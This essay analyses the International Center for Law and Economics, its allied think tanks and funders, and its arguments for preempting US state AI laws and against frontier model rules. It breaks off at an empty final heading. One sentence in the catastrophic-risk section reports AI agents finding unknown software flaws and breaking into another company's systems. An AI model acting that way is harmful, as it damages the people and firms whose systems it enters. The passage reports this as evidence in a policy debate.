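# The International Center for Law and Economics and its allies in the debate over AI regulation

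## What ICLE is, who its allies are and who funds them

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is a nonprofit think tank in Portland, Oregon. It works mostly on competition policy, telecommunications and the regulation of technology companies, and in recent years it has argued in several countries against new laws specific to artificial intelligence. It usually makes its arguments in regulatory comments, which are written submissions that anyone may send to a government body that has asked for views. ICLE also publishes policy papers and runs a blog, Truth on the Market, written by its staff and scholars from other groups.

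Several US states have passed their own AI laws, and critics call the result a patchwork, meaning many differing state laws on the same subject. ICLE favors federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A moratorium is a blunter version that bars states from enacting or enforcing AI-specific laws for a fixed period. In the meantime, ICLE would rely on technology-neutral law, which forbids harms such as fraud or discrimination whatever tool causes them. Safety advocates, on the other side of the debate, are people and groups who want binding rules against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

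### Origins, size and staff

Law and economics is the study of legal rules by their costs, benefits and effects on incentives. Geoffrey Manne, who founded ICLE in 2009, is the son of Henry Manne, one of the field's founders, who set up the first academic center devoted to it in 1973, according to ICLE's *About Us*. The younger Manne worked as a research assistant to Judge Richard Posner, another of the field's founders, and practiced antitrust law before he became a law professor. In 2006 he joined Microsoft's legal department to run its academic program in law and economics, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2022).

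ICLE's tax filings appear under the name International Policy Network. According to ProPublica's page of those filings, *International Policy Network*, revenue in 2024 was $7.37 million, 96 percent of it from contributions. Spending was $6.07 million, roughly triple the $1.9 million spent in 2019. Filings from before 2019 don't show ICLE's size, because Manne took over the corporation from Julian Morris, now a senior scholar at ICLE, only in December 2018.

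A small group at ICLE writes on AI. Kristian Stout directs innovation policy, Eric Fruits directs economic research, and Ben Sperry is a senior scholar and lead counsel. These three wrote the comments on AI that ICLE (2025) sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Two others bring expertise in European law. Dirk Auer, who directs competition policy, has a doctorate in competition law from Liège, and Mikolaj Barczentewicz teaches law at the University of Surrey. An earlier submission, *ICLE AI Accountability Policy Comments* (Stout, Albrecht and colleagues, 2023), answered a request from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Manne was one of its six authors.

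### Error-cost reasoning

ICLE's main argument about AI comes from competition law. In 1984 Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who soon became a federal judge, pointed out that courts judge business practices on imperfect information and will therefore err in both directions. As ICLE's *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook* sets out, he wanted rules that minimize the total cost of harmful practices that escape the law, good practices that the law condemns or deters, and running the system.

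Few people object to adding up costs, but the next step in the argument is contested. As the Cato Institute (2020) explained it in its magazine *Regulation*, when a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, the loss lasts until a later court overturns the precedent, whereas a monopolist wrongly left alone charges high prices that attract competitors, who wear the monopoly down. ICLE still used this argument in comments to Canada's competition authority, reprinted in its *Spotlight* (2026), where it described the costs of wrongly blocked mergers as durable and said that mistaken failures to act are more likely to correct themselves.

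How sure a regulator should be before banning a practice depends on how long the market and the law take to correct mistakes. Suppose a practice does society one unit of harm a year if it is harmful and one unit of good a year if it is useful. Let *p* be the probability that it is harmful, *M* the years the market needs to correct the mistake of allowing a harmful practice, and *L* the years the law needs to correct the mistake of banning a useful one. Ignoring administrative costs, a ban is worthwhile only if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means that *p* must exceed *L* / (*L* + *M*). To use invented numbers, if the law takes 20 years and the market takes 5, the regulator should be more than 80 percent sure of harm before acting. If both take equally long, the threshold is 50 percent. If the law takes 5 years and the market takes 20, it is 20 percent.

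So an opponent can accept the whole method and reach the opposite policy. Jonathan Baker, a former head of the economics bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), did roughly that in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis* (2015). He treats error-cost analysis as a neutral tool and disputes the assumptions antitrust conservatives use in it, including that markets correct themselves and that mistaken precedents outlast market power.

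When a House subcommittee asked Manne for his views on digital markets, he urged restraint and case-by-case enforcement of current law, and suggested that Congress pay for better data and research (*Requested Statement on Antitrust in Digital Markets*, 2020). ICLE gives similar advice on AI. It recommends what it calls strategic forbearance, in which governments delay AI-specific rules while existing law applies and evidence comes in. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from delaying a decision that is hard to reverse.

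The argument may not carry over from antitrust to AI regulation. In antitrust, a rival entering the market corrects a mistaken failure to intervene. If an AI system wrongly denies people loans, a new competitor may win later customers, but the people already denied need a court and a law that fits their case to get compensation. Some harms are also as hard to reverse as any statute, so waiting to regulate carries risks too. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto 2025) argues that the two principles, which rival interest groups press on AI policymakers, are compatible in their weak forms. These forms require a full account of error costs, including those of wrongly keeping an innovation from spreading. On that reading, the disagreement is about how large and lasting the errors are, which has to be settled separately for each harm.

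### The allied groups

The Mercatus Center is a free-market research center at George Mason University in Virginia. Much of its technology work starts from "permissionless innovation", the presumption that people may try new things without prior approval. Adam Thierer, who later moved to the R Street Institute, used the phrase as the title of a 2014 Mercatus book. The center's scholars write about AI in relation to competition, state regulation and worker training.

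R Street is a center-right think tank in Washington with close personal ties to ICLE. In recent comments on a proposed FTC policy statement about AI accuracy, it drew on a paper by Manne and Sperry to question whether the FTC could treat the ideological design or output of an AI system as consumer deception, according to ICLE's *Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry Cited in R Street Comments*.

The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that works on many issues besides technology. Its work on AI regulation comes mainly from Jennifer Huddleston, who writes about what it costs businesses to comply with differing state laws. TechFreedom, which Berin Szóka founded and leads, is a smaller Washington group of lawyers. It tends to focus on how new technology raises questions of free speech and the legal limits on agencies.

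All four groups distrust rules made before anyone has demonstrated a harm. They differ mostly in emphasis, but preemption is a source of tension because it uses federal power to remove state rules. A libertarian who distrusts both levels of government has to decide which to fear more. That decision is easier for a group that mainly wants one national market than for one that mainly wants weaker agencies.

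People often move between these organizations. Ian Adams worked at R Street and then at TechFreedom before becoming ICLE's executive director in April 2020, according to the Federalist Society. InfluenceWatch, an online directory run by a conservative research group, reports that ICLE's editor-in-chief, R.J. Lehmann, co-founded R Street and that Sperry was once a legal fellow at TechFreedom. ICANNWiki's *Geoffrey Manne* lists Manne as a senior fellow at TechFreedom while he was running ICLE. Manne and Alden Abbott of Mercatus also both sat on the advisory board of the Antitrust Education Project, a group that campaigned against the Biden administration's competition officials.

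Abbott also writes for Truth on the Market, as do Brent Skorup of Cato and Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom. But the site's *Authors* page also lists several people who have long argued for tougher antitrust enforcement, including Steven Salop, Hal Singer, and Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge. Writing for the site is therefore weak evidence of an alliance unless the content also suggests one.

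In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, a post on the blog, Mercatus research fellow Satya Marar (2026) responded to the Trump administration's proposed framework for federal AI legislation. Marar opens by quoting with approval ICLE's Stout, who had praised the framework's "light-touch federal approach", and then asks for more: a federal privacy law that overrides state laws, full tax deductions for AI training and infrastructure, faster permits, and restraint by antitrust agencies until they have concrete evidence of harm. The last request applies error-cost reasoning to AI companies.

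Marar quotes Huddleston's argument that a company facing twenty state privacy laws cannot simply obey the strictest, because the laws follow different models. Complying with one does not ensure compliance with the next, and each adds its own cost. Marar adds that small firms suffer most because they have fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost. This is a serious argument regardless of who makes it.

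The supporting evidence is more uneven. Marar puts the cost of complying with California's privacy law at $55 billion for somewhere between 15,643 and 570,066 businesses, so the average cost per business could be anywhere from about $96,000 to $3.5 million. Marar also writes that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that failed in Congress, did not preempt state laws, but it would have overridden most state privacy law, with a list of exceptions. For the economic gains from AI, Marar takes an estimate cited by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Facebook's parent company, Meta. The article is by one ally, appears on the site of a second, quotes a third and relies on an industry association, which shows how arguments circulate among these groups but not that anyone coordinated them.

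### Who pays

That trade association has also given money to ICLE. InfluenceWatch found a $100,000 grant in the association's tax filing for 2022. InfluenceWatch also found grants to ICLE of $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation in the same year and $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021. The Koch grant was about 12 percent of ICLE's revenue for 2021, and the other two together were about 5 percent for 2022. For most of ICLE's revenue in those years, it is not publicly known who gave how much.

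In September 2018, *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, reported that Google funded ICLE. It also reported that Manne had disclosed this support in testimony to Congress, but in only four of ten papers on matters important to Google between 2010 and 2016. The group's August 2023 report, *Under Antitrust Pressure, Amazon Taps Bork Legacy*, named Amazon, Facebook and Google as funders of both ICLE and Mercatus. Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* found two other allies, R Street and TechFreedom, on Google's list of recipients in 2021. The Tech Transparency Project has faced questions about its own donors. In 2017, the only funder of its Google project to have come forward was Oracle, which was then suing Google.

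ICLE acknowledges the support. Truth on the Market's disclosures page lists fifteen companies and trade associations that give or have given to ICLE, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. The page gives no date or amounts, and part of it must be old, since it includes Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. The site's authors say that none of them has ever changed a view for money, and concede with some humor that this may only mean "no one has yet offered us enough to do so". ICLE also says that it takes no government grants and does no contract research.

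ICLE's reply answers the charge that donors pay it to change its opinions. It doesn't rule out that donors do something simpler, which is to find people who already hold a convenient opinion and pay for more of their work. This compromises nobody's integrity, but the opinion still reaches more officials than it otherwise would. The history of the error-cost argument fits this explanation fairly well, since Easterbrook published it long before Google existed, and the growth in ICLE's budget has paid for more people to apply it.

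Safety advocates have wealthy backers too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded the Center for AI Safety and many other groups in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic, which builds frontier models. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

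A funding record can show who wanted an argument to be heard and where a reader should check the figures with extra care, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong and is a poor predictor of conclusions. Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021) counted 58 organizations that had taken money from all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon, including the American Antitrust Institute, which favors stronger enforcement. Baker, the critic of error-cost conservatism, was a senior consultant at a firm that advised Google. The same 2021 page also gives a counterexample, in which the New America Foundation pushed out a prominent critic of Google after reportedly receiving a complaint from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and a major donor.

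### Four kinds of evidence of influence

The evidence on whether ICLE changes what governments do falls into four levels of strength. The weakest is that ICLE made a submission. Its 2023 comments on AI accountability, for example, show only that it gave its views.

A citation is somewhat better evidence of influence, because it shows that someone found the work useful, but its weight depends on who cites it. R Street's use of Manne and Sperry shows that an ally read their paper. It would mean much more if a regulator quoted the same paper in the reasons for a rule. Personal access is about as strong as a citation. Dean Alderucci, an academic affiliate of ICLE, has advised the House science committee on AI, according to ICLE's list of affiliates. This gives ICLE a possible way to reach the committee but doesn't show that ICLE has used it.

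A policy that comes to match what ICLE asked for is even stronger evidence of its influence. But Mercatus, R Street and the technology companies often want the same thing, and the officials may have wanted it before any of them wrote. Timing helps a little in identifying ICLE's influence, as does unusual wording or a proposal that nobody else was making.

The strongest evidence of ICLE's influence is a record that it changed a decision, such as an agency's explanation that it dropped a clause because of ICLE's comment, or a legislator's emails showing that an amendment began as ICLE's draft.

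## The campaign to override US state AI laws

ICLE argued for federal preemption in three documents in 2025, and its proposals changed over the year. In March, Stout (2025) told the White House science office in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that federal guidelines should override contradictory state and local rules and set minimum transparency standards for each type of AI application. In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Stout defended it in a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market legal group. By October the moratorium had failed, and ICLE wanted something narrower. It told the science office that Congress should bar states from regulating the design, development, training and validation of AI models, but leave them free to enforce general laws against fraud, discrimination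 and unsafe products.

### The cost argument

Like Marar, Stout starts from the point that compliance costs are mostly fixed and so burden small firms most. He adds that the costs multiply when a company operates in several states, because it must meet the strictest requirements of them all. That doesn't quite follow. If fifty laws require the same kind of thing in different amounts, a company that meets the strictest has met them all, so the others add almost no cost. If the laws require different things, as Huddleston says privacy laws do, their costs add up, but they multiply only if each new law makes the others more expensive to obey.

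ICLE's best example of how costs add up is a company that sells hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California. The company has to follow three sets of definitions, with different rules on audits, records and disclosure. But the New York City and California rules mainly govern how employers use such software, so ICLE's own proposal probably wouldn't override them.

ICLE also argues that one state's law can become a de facto national standard. Its example is California's AB 2013, which requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish documentation about their training data. ICLE reasons that developers cannot train a different model for each state. But companies can publish this documentation without retraining their models. The argument would be stronger against a state law that restricted which data developers could use for training.

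### Testing the numbers

In its October comments, ICLE says the cost of premature regulation "is not speculative", then gives its largest figure, which is a projection of the cost of privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, estimated that differing state privacy laws would cost companies $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or about $1 trillion over a decade. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual cost, about a fifth. ICLE doesn't compare that with small businesses' share of the economy, which would show whether they would pay a disproportionate amount.

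The estimate applies poorly to the laws that ICLE most wants Congress to override. A privacy law can cover almost any sizable business that keeps customer records, while a law on AI development covers only the far smaller number of companies that develop AI models.

Stout also cites a finding that regulation acts like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduces innovation by 5.4 percent. The economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen reached this finding by studying French labor rules that apply once a company has 50 employees. Their study is good evidence that rules can discourage innovation, but it can't show that compliance costs hurt the smallest firms most, because France exempted those firms from the rules.

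ICLE, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. About 100 measures passed, across 38 states, according to the same organization's figures in Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, an article in a libertarian magazine that favors preemption. So roughly one bill in eleven became law. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* analyzed a mixed group of 276 AI-related bills enacted since 2023, including measures for state investment in the AI industry.

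ICLE's own later count weakens the patchwork argument. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* reports that about three-quarters of the state bills it examined regulate what people do with AI rather than how developers build it. ICLE reasonably uses this to reassure critics that most state AI law would survive preemption. But if the same share holds for the measures that passed in 2025, only about 25 of them regulate model development.

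Other researchers have also found less conflict than the word "patchwork" suggests. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI* that state lawmakers moved that year from sweeping frameworks toward narrower rules centered on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the few states considering rules for developers mostly wanted disclosure, and that no outlier state was about to set policy for the country. But it saw a good case for federal rules on model development, where the industry is national and the federal government is building expertise.

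The American Civil Liberties Union and a Brown University center examined 1,804 state and federal bills and reported that legislators often borrow and refine one another's language (ACLU and CNTR 2026). Borrowing lowers compliance costs more when states copy a definition exactly than when each adjusts it. For example, Colorado's 2024 law applied to software that is a "substantial factor" in a decision, while New York City's covers hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The wording is similar, but a company still has to check its product against each definition.

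### The Commerce Clause argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly burden such commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision, a state law that treats local and outside companies alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

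In 2023 the Court made such challenges harder to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, it let stand a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in certain conditions, wherever the farm was. As ICLE reads the decision, the producers lost because they could still choose between raising some pigs to California's standard and no longer selling there.

ICLE argues that AI developers have no such choice. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, applies to models deployed in the state even if the base model was built elsewhere. The developer of an open-source model can't control where other people use it, so it must either follow the strictest state's law or not release the model. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, draws a similar distinction in the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointing out that California did not force out-of-state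 farmers to change their entire production process.

This works better for open-source models than for those that companies run on their own servers. Such a company can refuse to serve customers in one state. Stout's May paper mentions a similar case, in which companies have disabled many advanced AI features in products for the European Union. Giving up California's customers would be very expensive, but by ICLE's own account, the Court in *Ross* did not count such lost sales as a substantial burden on commerce.

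The other half of the *Pike* test is local benefit. ICLE expects the benefit of state AI laws to be marginal because, it says, safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety", but it offers no evidence for this. ICLE does not rely on the courts. It treats the limits of the doctrine as a reason for action by Congress, which can override a state law whether or not that law would survive *Pike*.

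### Where the line would run

ICLE looks to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 for the wording of a federal statute. That act forbids state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, used the same act to criticize the moratorium. LawAI pointed out that the act covered a few named subjects and that Congress cut federal regulation of those subjects at the same time. The moratorium would have blocked nearly any state law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, the equivalent of a ban on state laws regulating airplanes.

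ICLE's October proposal largely meets this objection, since it too names its subjects. But in it ICLE asks for the words "related to", which the Supreme Court has read broadly in airline cases. ICLE's survey of state bills suggests how broadly those words might apply. If a state fraud law makes developers share liability for what their users do, ICLE regards it as, in practice, a rule about how developers build models, because they would have to change their designs to avoid being sued.

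It is similarly unclear which laws states would keep. The moratorium exempted "generally applicable" laws, and ICLE would also preserve general ones, but the term has no agreed meaning here. For example, a state privacy law might cover every large business and also contain one section on automated decisions. A court could treat the whole law as general or strike out that section.

### The failures of 2025

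Stout's paper appeared about a month before the Senate voted on the moratorium, and ICLE also published a short version, *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*. State officials of both parties were organizing against the moratorium. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it in May, and 260 state legislators did the same in June. They argued that states had acted against harms such as deceptive deepfakes while Congress had not, and that a moratorium would leave people unprotected.

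Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to put the moratorium into that summer's budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against it.

Two months later, R Street's Thierer argued for preemption before a House Judiciary subcommittee. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, urged Congress to override state rules on frontier models and on bias audits during development, and to leave states to deal with harmful uses under general law. The statement quotes Stout's May paper twice, once for the phrase "regulatory cacophony" and once for a sentence about how differing state rules could impede data sharing. Frazier also testified, according to the House Judiciary Committee's record. Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued against preemption at the same hearing.

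Thierer regularly testifies before Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives (2024) lists him and Cato's Huddleston as witnesses at a March 2024 hearing. That June he appeared before the Joint Economic Committee, where his submitted statement addressed AI and economic growth (Thierer, 2024). A web search found no ICLE witness at a congressional hearing on AI, although a full check of the hearing records might find one. ICLE's scholars have mostly written to agencies instead.

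The known citations of Stout on preemption also come from allies. Reason quoted his argument that a patchwork of state laws would be costly and still fail to protect consumers. Andy Jung of TechFreedom linked to the May paper in a 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, which had published the paper. No legislator or agency is known to have cited Stout on preemption, so Thierer's testimony is the paper's closest known connection to Congress.

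The dates also suggest that ICLE did not originate the distinction between developing AI and using it, at least in this debate. Stout's May paper defended the whole moratorium. Thierer proposed the narrower approach in September, the same month the Carnegie Endowment singled out model development, and ICLE proposed it in October. Any of them may have had the idea earlier, but a legislator who adopted it could have got it from several sources.

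In November Republican lawmakers tried again to override state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump wanted preemption in the annual defense bill or in a separate bill. Several House Republicans objected that it infringed on the states' authority, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for it. A separate bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri were opposed.

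### The executive order and Colorado

On December 11, 2025, Trump turned to an executive order. The president can't repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

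Of the agencies that the order gave a March 11 deadline, only the Justice Department met it, according to Jung. The Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of onerous laws in June, which delayed the Federal Communications Commission because its task depended on the list. Meanwhile, R Street lobbied Congress. In January it published a *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a request for temporary preemption while Congress worked on a national framework.

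The administration's main success was in Colorado. The state's 2024 law required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It defined these as systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. The court then halted enforcement altogether. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notice. In EPIC's view, it removed many important safety and testing requirements.

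Jung counts this as a legal victory for the task force, but no court ruled on whether the law was constitutional. The state had also been backing away from the law for two years. Polis, a Democrat, criticized it in his 2024 signing statement and called on Congress to preempt laws like it. He endorsed the moratorium in May 2025, and legislators postponed the law that August. The lawsuit probably hastened the retreat. ICLE had used Colorado's law as an example of the patchwork, but Polis held the same view before Stout wrote his paper, so his position is poor evidence of ICLE's influence.

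### Back to Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The framework, which Stout praised for its light touch, would also shield developers from some lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the technology industry welcomed the framework but that a lack of consensus in Congress could doom it. In *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, called the framework "Mad Max for the AI industry".

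In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal rules would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law. R Street's comments, which drew on Manne and Sperry's paper about deception, questioned a different part of the commission's authority. R Street thus used ICLE's work to argue against part of the administration's approach, even though ICLE shares the goal of limiting state AI laws.

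The most serious bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, their June 4 draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States would have kept their laws on the use and deployment of AI, but the draft would have overridden AB 2013, the California law in ICLE's example.

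This is close to the line that ICLE drew in October 2025, but the rest of the draft differs from what ICLE recommended. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would have moved to the federal level some of the procedures that ICLE considers nearly useless for safety. The preemption was also temporary, whereas ICLE had asked for a statute modeled on an airline law that has no expiry date.

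Carson objected that the draft turned the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum and stopped states from responding to new harms. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks. Anthropic argued that courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states, which suggests that not all AI companies want the broadest preemption they can get. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress was no nearer agreement by September.

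Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. General laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and protections for children would remain. On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would override state laws only where they protect people less than the federal act.

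As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), so Trahan's version may have the better prospects. It would give ICLE little of what it wants, because it would set a federal minimum that California or New York could still exceed. A developer that couldn't avoid those states would still have to follow the strictest rule.

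## The dispute with safety advocates over frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, and the federal preemption bills would weaken or override much of what they require. Safety advocates regard these laws as a bare minimum. ICLE's arguments apply against all three, although it criticized only New York's by name in its October 2025 comments to the White House science office.

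### The case for waiting

The argument for strategic forbearance is that AI covers many technologies whose uses nobody can yet list, so a detailed rule written now will probably forbid some useful things and miss some harmful ones. On this view, a government that waits can write a better rule later, and it avoids the risk of being stuck with a mistake. ICLE quotes Manne and his colleague Gus Hurwitz, who argue that no market removes a bad regulation the way customers can reject a bad product. Stout (2025), in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, adds that AI rules may be obsolete within a few years while the damage to innovation lasts much longer.

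ICLE takes the idea of option value from a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on the development of natural areas. Nobody can fully restore a canyon after damming it, so uncertainty about the canyon's value is a reason to delay building the dam. ICLE instead uses option value to argue for delaying regulation. Which use fits AI depends on whether the regulation or the harm from AI would be harder to undo.

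ICLE also argues that existing law covers most of the harms, which would make waiting safer. Its examples include the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work, and a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup over recruiting software that automatically rejected older applicants. These cases are good evidence that technology-neutral law can reach fraud and discrimination, but not that it can handle an accident that kills many people or does billions of dollars of damage.

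Existing law mostly deals with harm on that scale by letting victims sue the developer afterward. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Plaintiffs would have to prove negligence, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care is. Calo still expects negligence suits to push companies toward better testing, as they did in computer security. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

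In its 2023 comments on AI accountability, ICLE seemed open to stronger liability, suggesting that the government examine how strict liability or product liability might work for AI. More recently, it has grouped shared liability for developers with the design rules it wants Congress to override. The White House framework that Stout praised would also shield developers from some lawsuits. Each liability shield Congress grants would weaken the claim that existing law is enough.

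### The spaceflight precedent

ICLE's model for strategic forbearance is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. By ICLE's account, the act stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing, disclose the vehicle's safety record and obtain consent. The FAA continued to license launches, investigate accidents and enforce safety standards for the general public.

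As Stout specifies, the pause covered only rules to protect crew and participants, who had agreed to take the risk. The FAA kept its authority to protect other people from falling rockets. Frontier AI laws mainly address dangers to people who have not agreed to the risk, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and those dangers resemble the ones the FAA continued to regulate.

A frontier AI law that faithfully copied the 2004 act would include federal licenses, written disclosure of known dangers, accident investigations and a power to regulate after a serious incident. ICLE opposed a general licensing system for AI in 2023. The moratorium that Stout defended with this precedent would have created none of these safeguards. It would have restrained the states when no federal agency had powers over AI comparable to those the FAA has over rockets.

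ICLE credits the act with the growth of a commercial space industry, including reusable rockets and lunar landers. But reusable rockets have mostly carried satellites and cargo, and the landers have flown without crews. Passenger-safety rules would hardly have affected them, so their success is weak evidence that pausing those rules helped. Congress originally set the pause to end in 2012 but extended it several times, which might worry anyone asked to accept a temporary delay.

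### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a safety rule costs 10 in each of two periods and prevents all the harm while it is in force. There is a 10 percent chance that the risk is real. If it is, it does harm *H* in each period without the rule. After the first period, everyone knows whether the risk is real.

If the government can't repeal the rule, acting now costs 20. Waiting costs an expected 0.1*H* in the first period. The government then adopts the rule only if the risk has turned out to be real, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Waiting therefore costs less when 0.1*H* + 1 is less than 20, which means *H* is below 190.

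If the government can repeal the rule, acting now costs 10 in the first period and an expected 1 in the second, for a total of 11. Waiting still costs 0.1*H* + 1, so it costs less only when *H* is below 100. Assuming that rules are permanent raises that threshold to 190. But ICLE recommends that every new AI-specific rule expire or face periodic review, and a legislature that followed this advice would have much less reason to wait.

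Safety advocates reply that the harm may be permanent too. If a risk left alone in the first period keeps causing harm in the second, whatever the government does by then, the loss from waiting is 0.2*H*, and a repealable rule is worth having once *H* exceeds 55. For a harm as large as human extinction, almost any probability would justify almost any rule, which is a reason to be wary of both the calculation and the risk.

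The example also assumes that waiting will reveal whether the risk is real, even without a disclosure rule. In practice, developers see the problems first, and a government may learn of them late or never. Suppose that nobody outside the companies learns anything without a disclosure rule, and that *H* is 50. Doing nothing in both periods then has an expected cost of 10. A disclosure rule that prevents no harm itself, but reveals whether the risk is real, lowers this to 6, with 5 from harm in the first period and 1 from a safety rule in the second. The disclosure rule is worth having if it costs less than 4.

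Supporters of disclosure laws make roughly this argument. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. An essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, which LawAI (2026) summarizes, uses ICLE's own concept. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating for now but quickly build institutions, information channels and legal powers, because these take years to create and a government without them has fewer options later.

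A government can estimate *H* before a disaster happens. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

### ICLE on catastrophic risk

ICLE gives catastrophic risk only a few sentences in its main papers on AI. In 2023 it argued that new regulatory frameworks should not be based on the fear of a superintelligence that could wipe out humanity. It described AI systems at the time as advanced prediction engines, nowhere near general intelligence, but conceded that it might have to revisit this view as the technology progressed. AI agents have since found flaws unknown to the software's developers and used them to break into another company's systems, so ICLE arguably should revisit its view now.

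In May 2025, Stout instead set aside how likely existential risks are and called them "much more appropriate for Congress", which can consider the economy, national security and foreign policy together. This argument has considerable merit. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI commentary in favor of stronger disclosure rules, also expect the federal government to lead on national security because states often lack the expertise. But even if Congress should regulate these risks, Stout's argument doesn't settle how. If Congress overrides the state laws and passes nothing in their place, it leaves the risk to the courts and the companies.

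ICLE accepts some federal rules for frontier models. It asked for minimum transparency standards in March 2025, and its *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness* (2025) welcomed a federal role in setting standards for foundational models.

It also argues that regulation prevents benefits that nobody gets to see, and that precaution can do net harm even in an industry as hazardous as nuclear power. In the example, the rule costs more than 10 once lost benefits are included. This objection is fair and raises every threshold. ICLE also argues that compliance costs protect incumbents from small rivals, but this matters less here because the frontier laws apply mainly to large developers.

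### Whether protocols, disclosures and audits help

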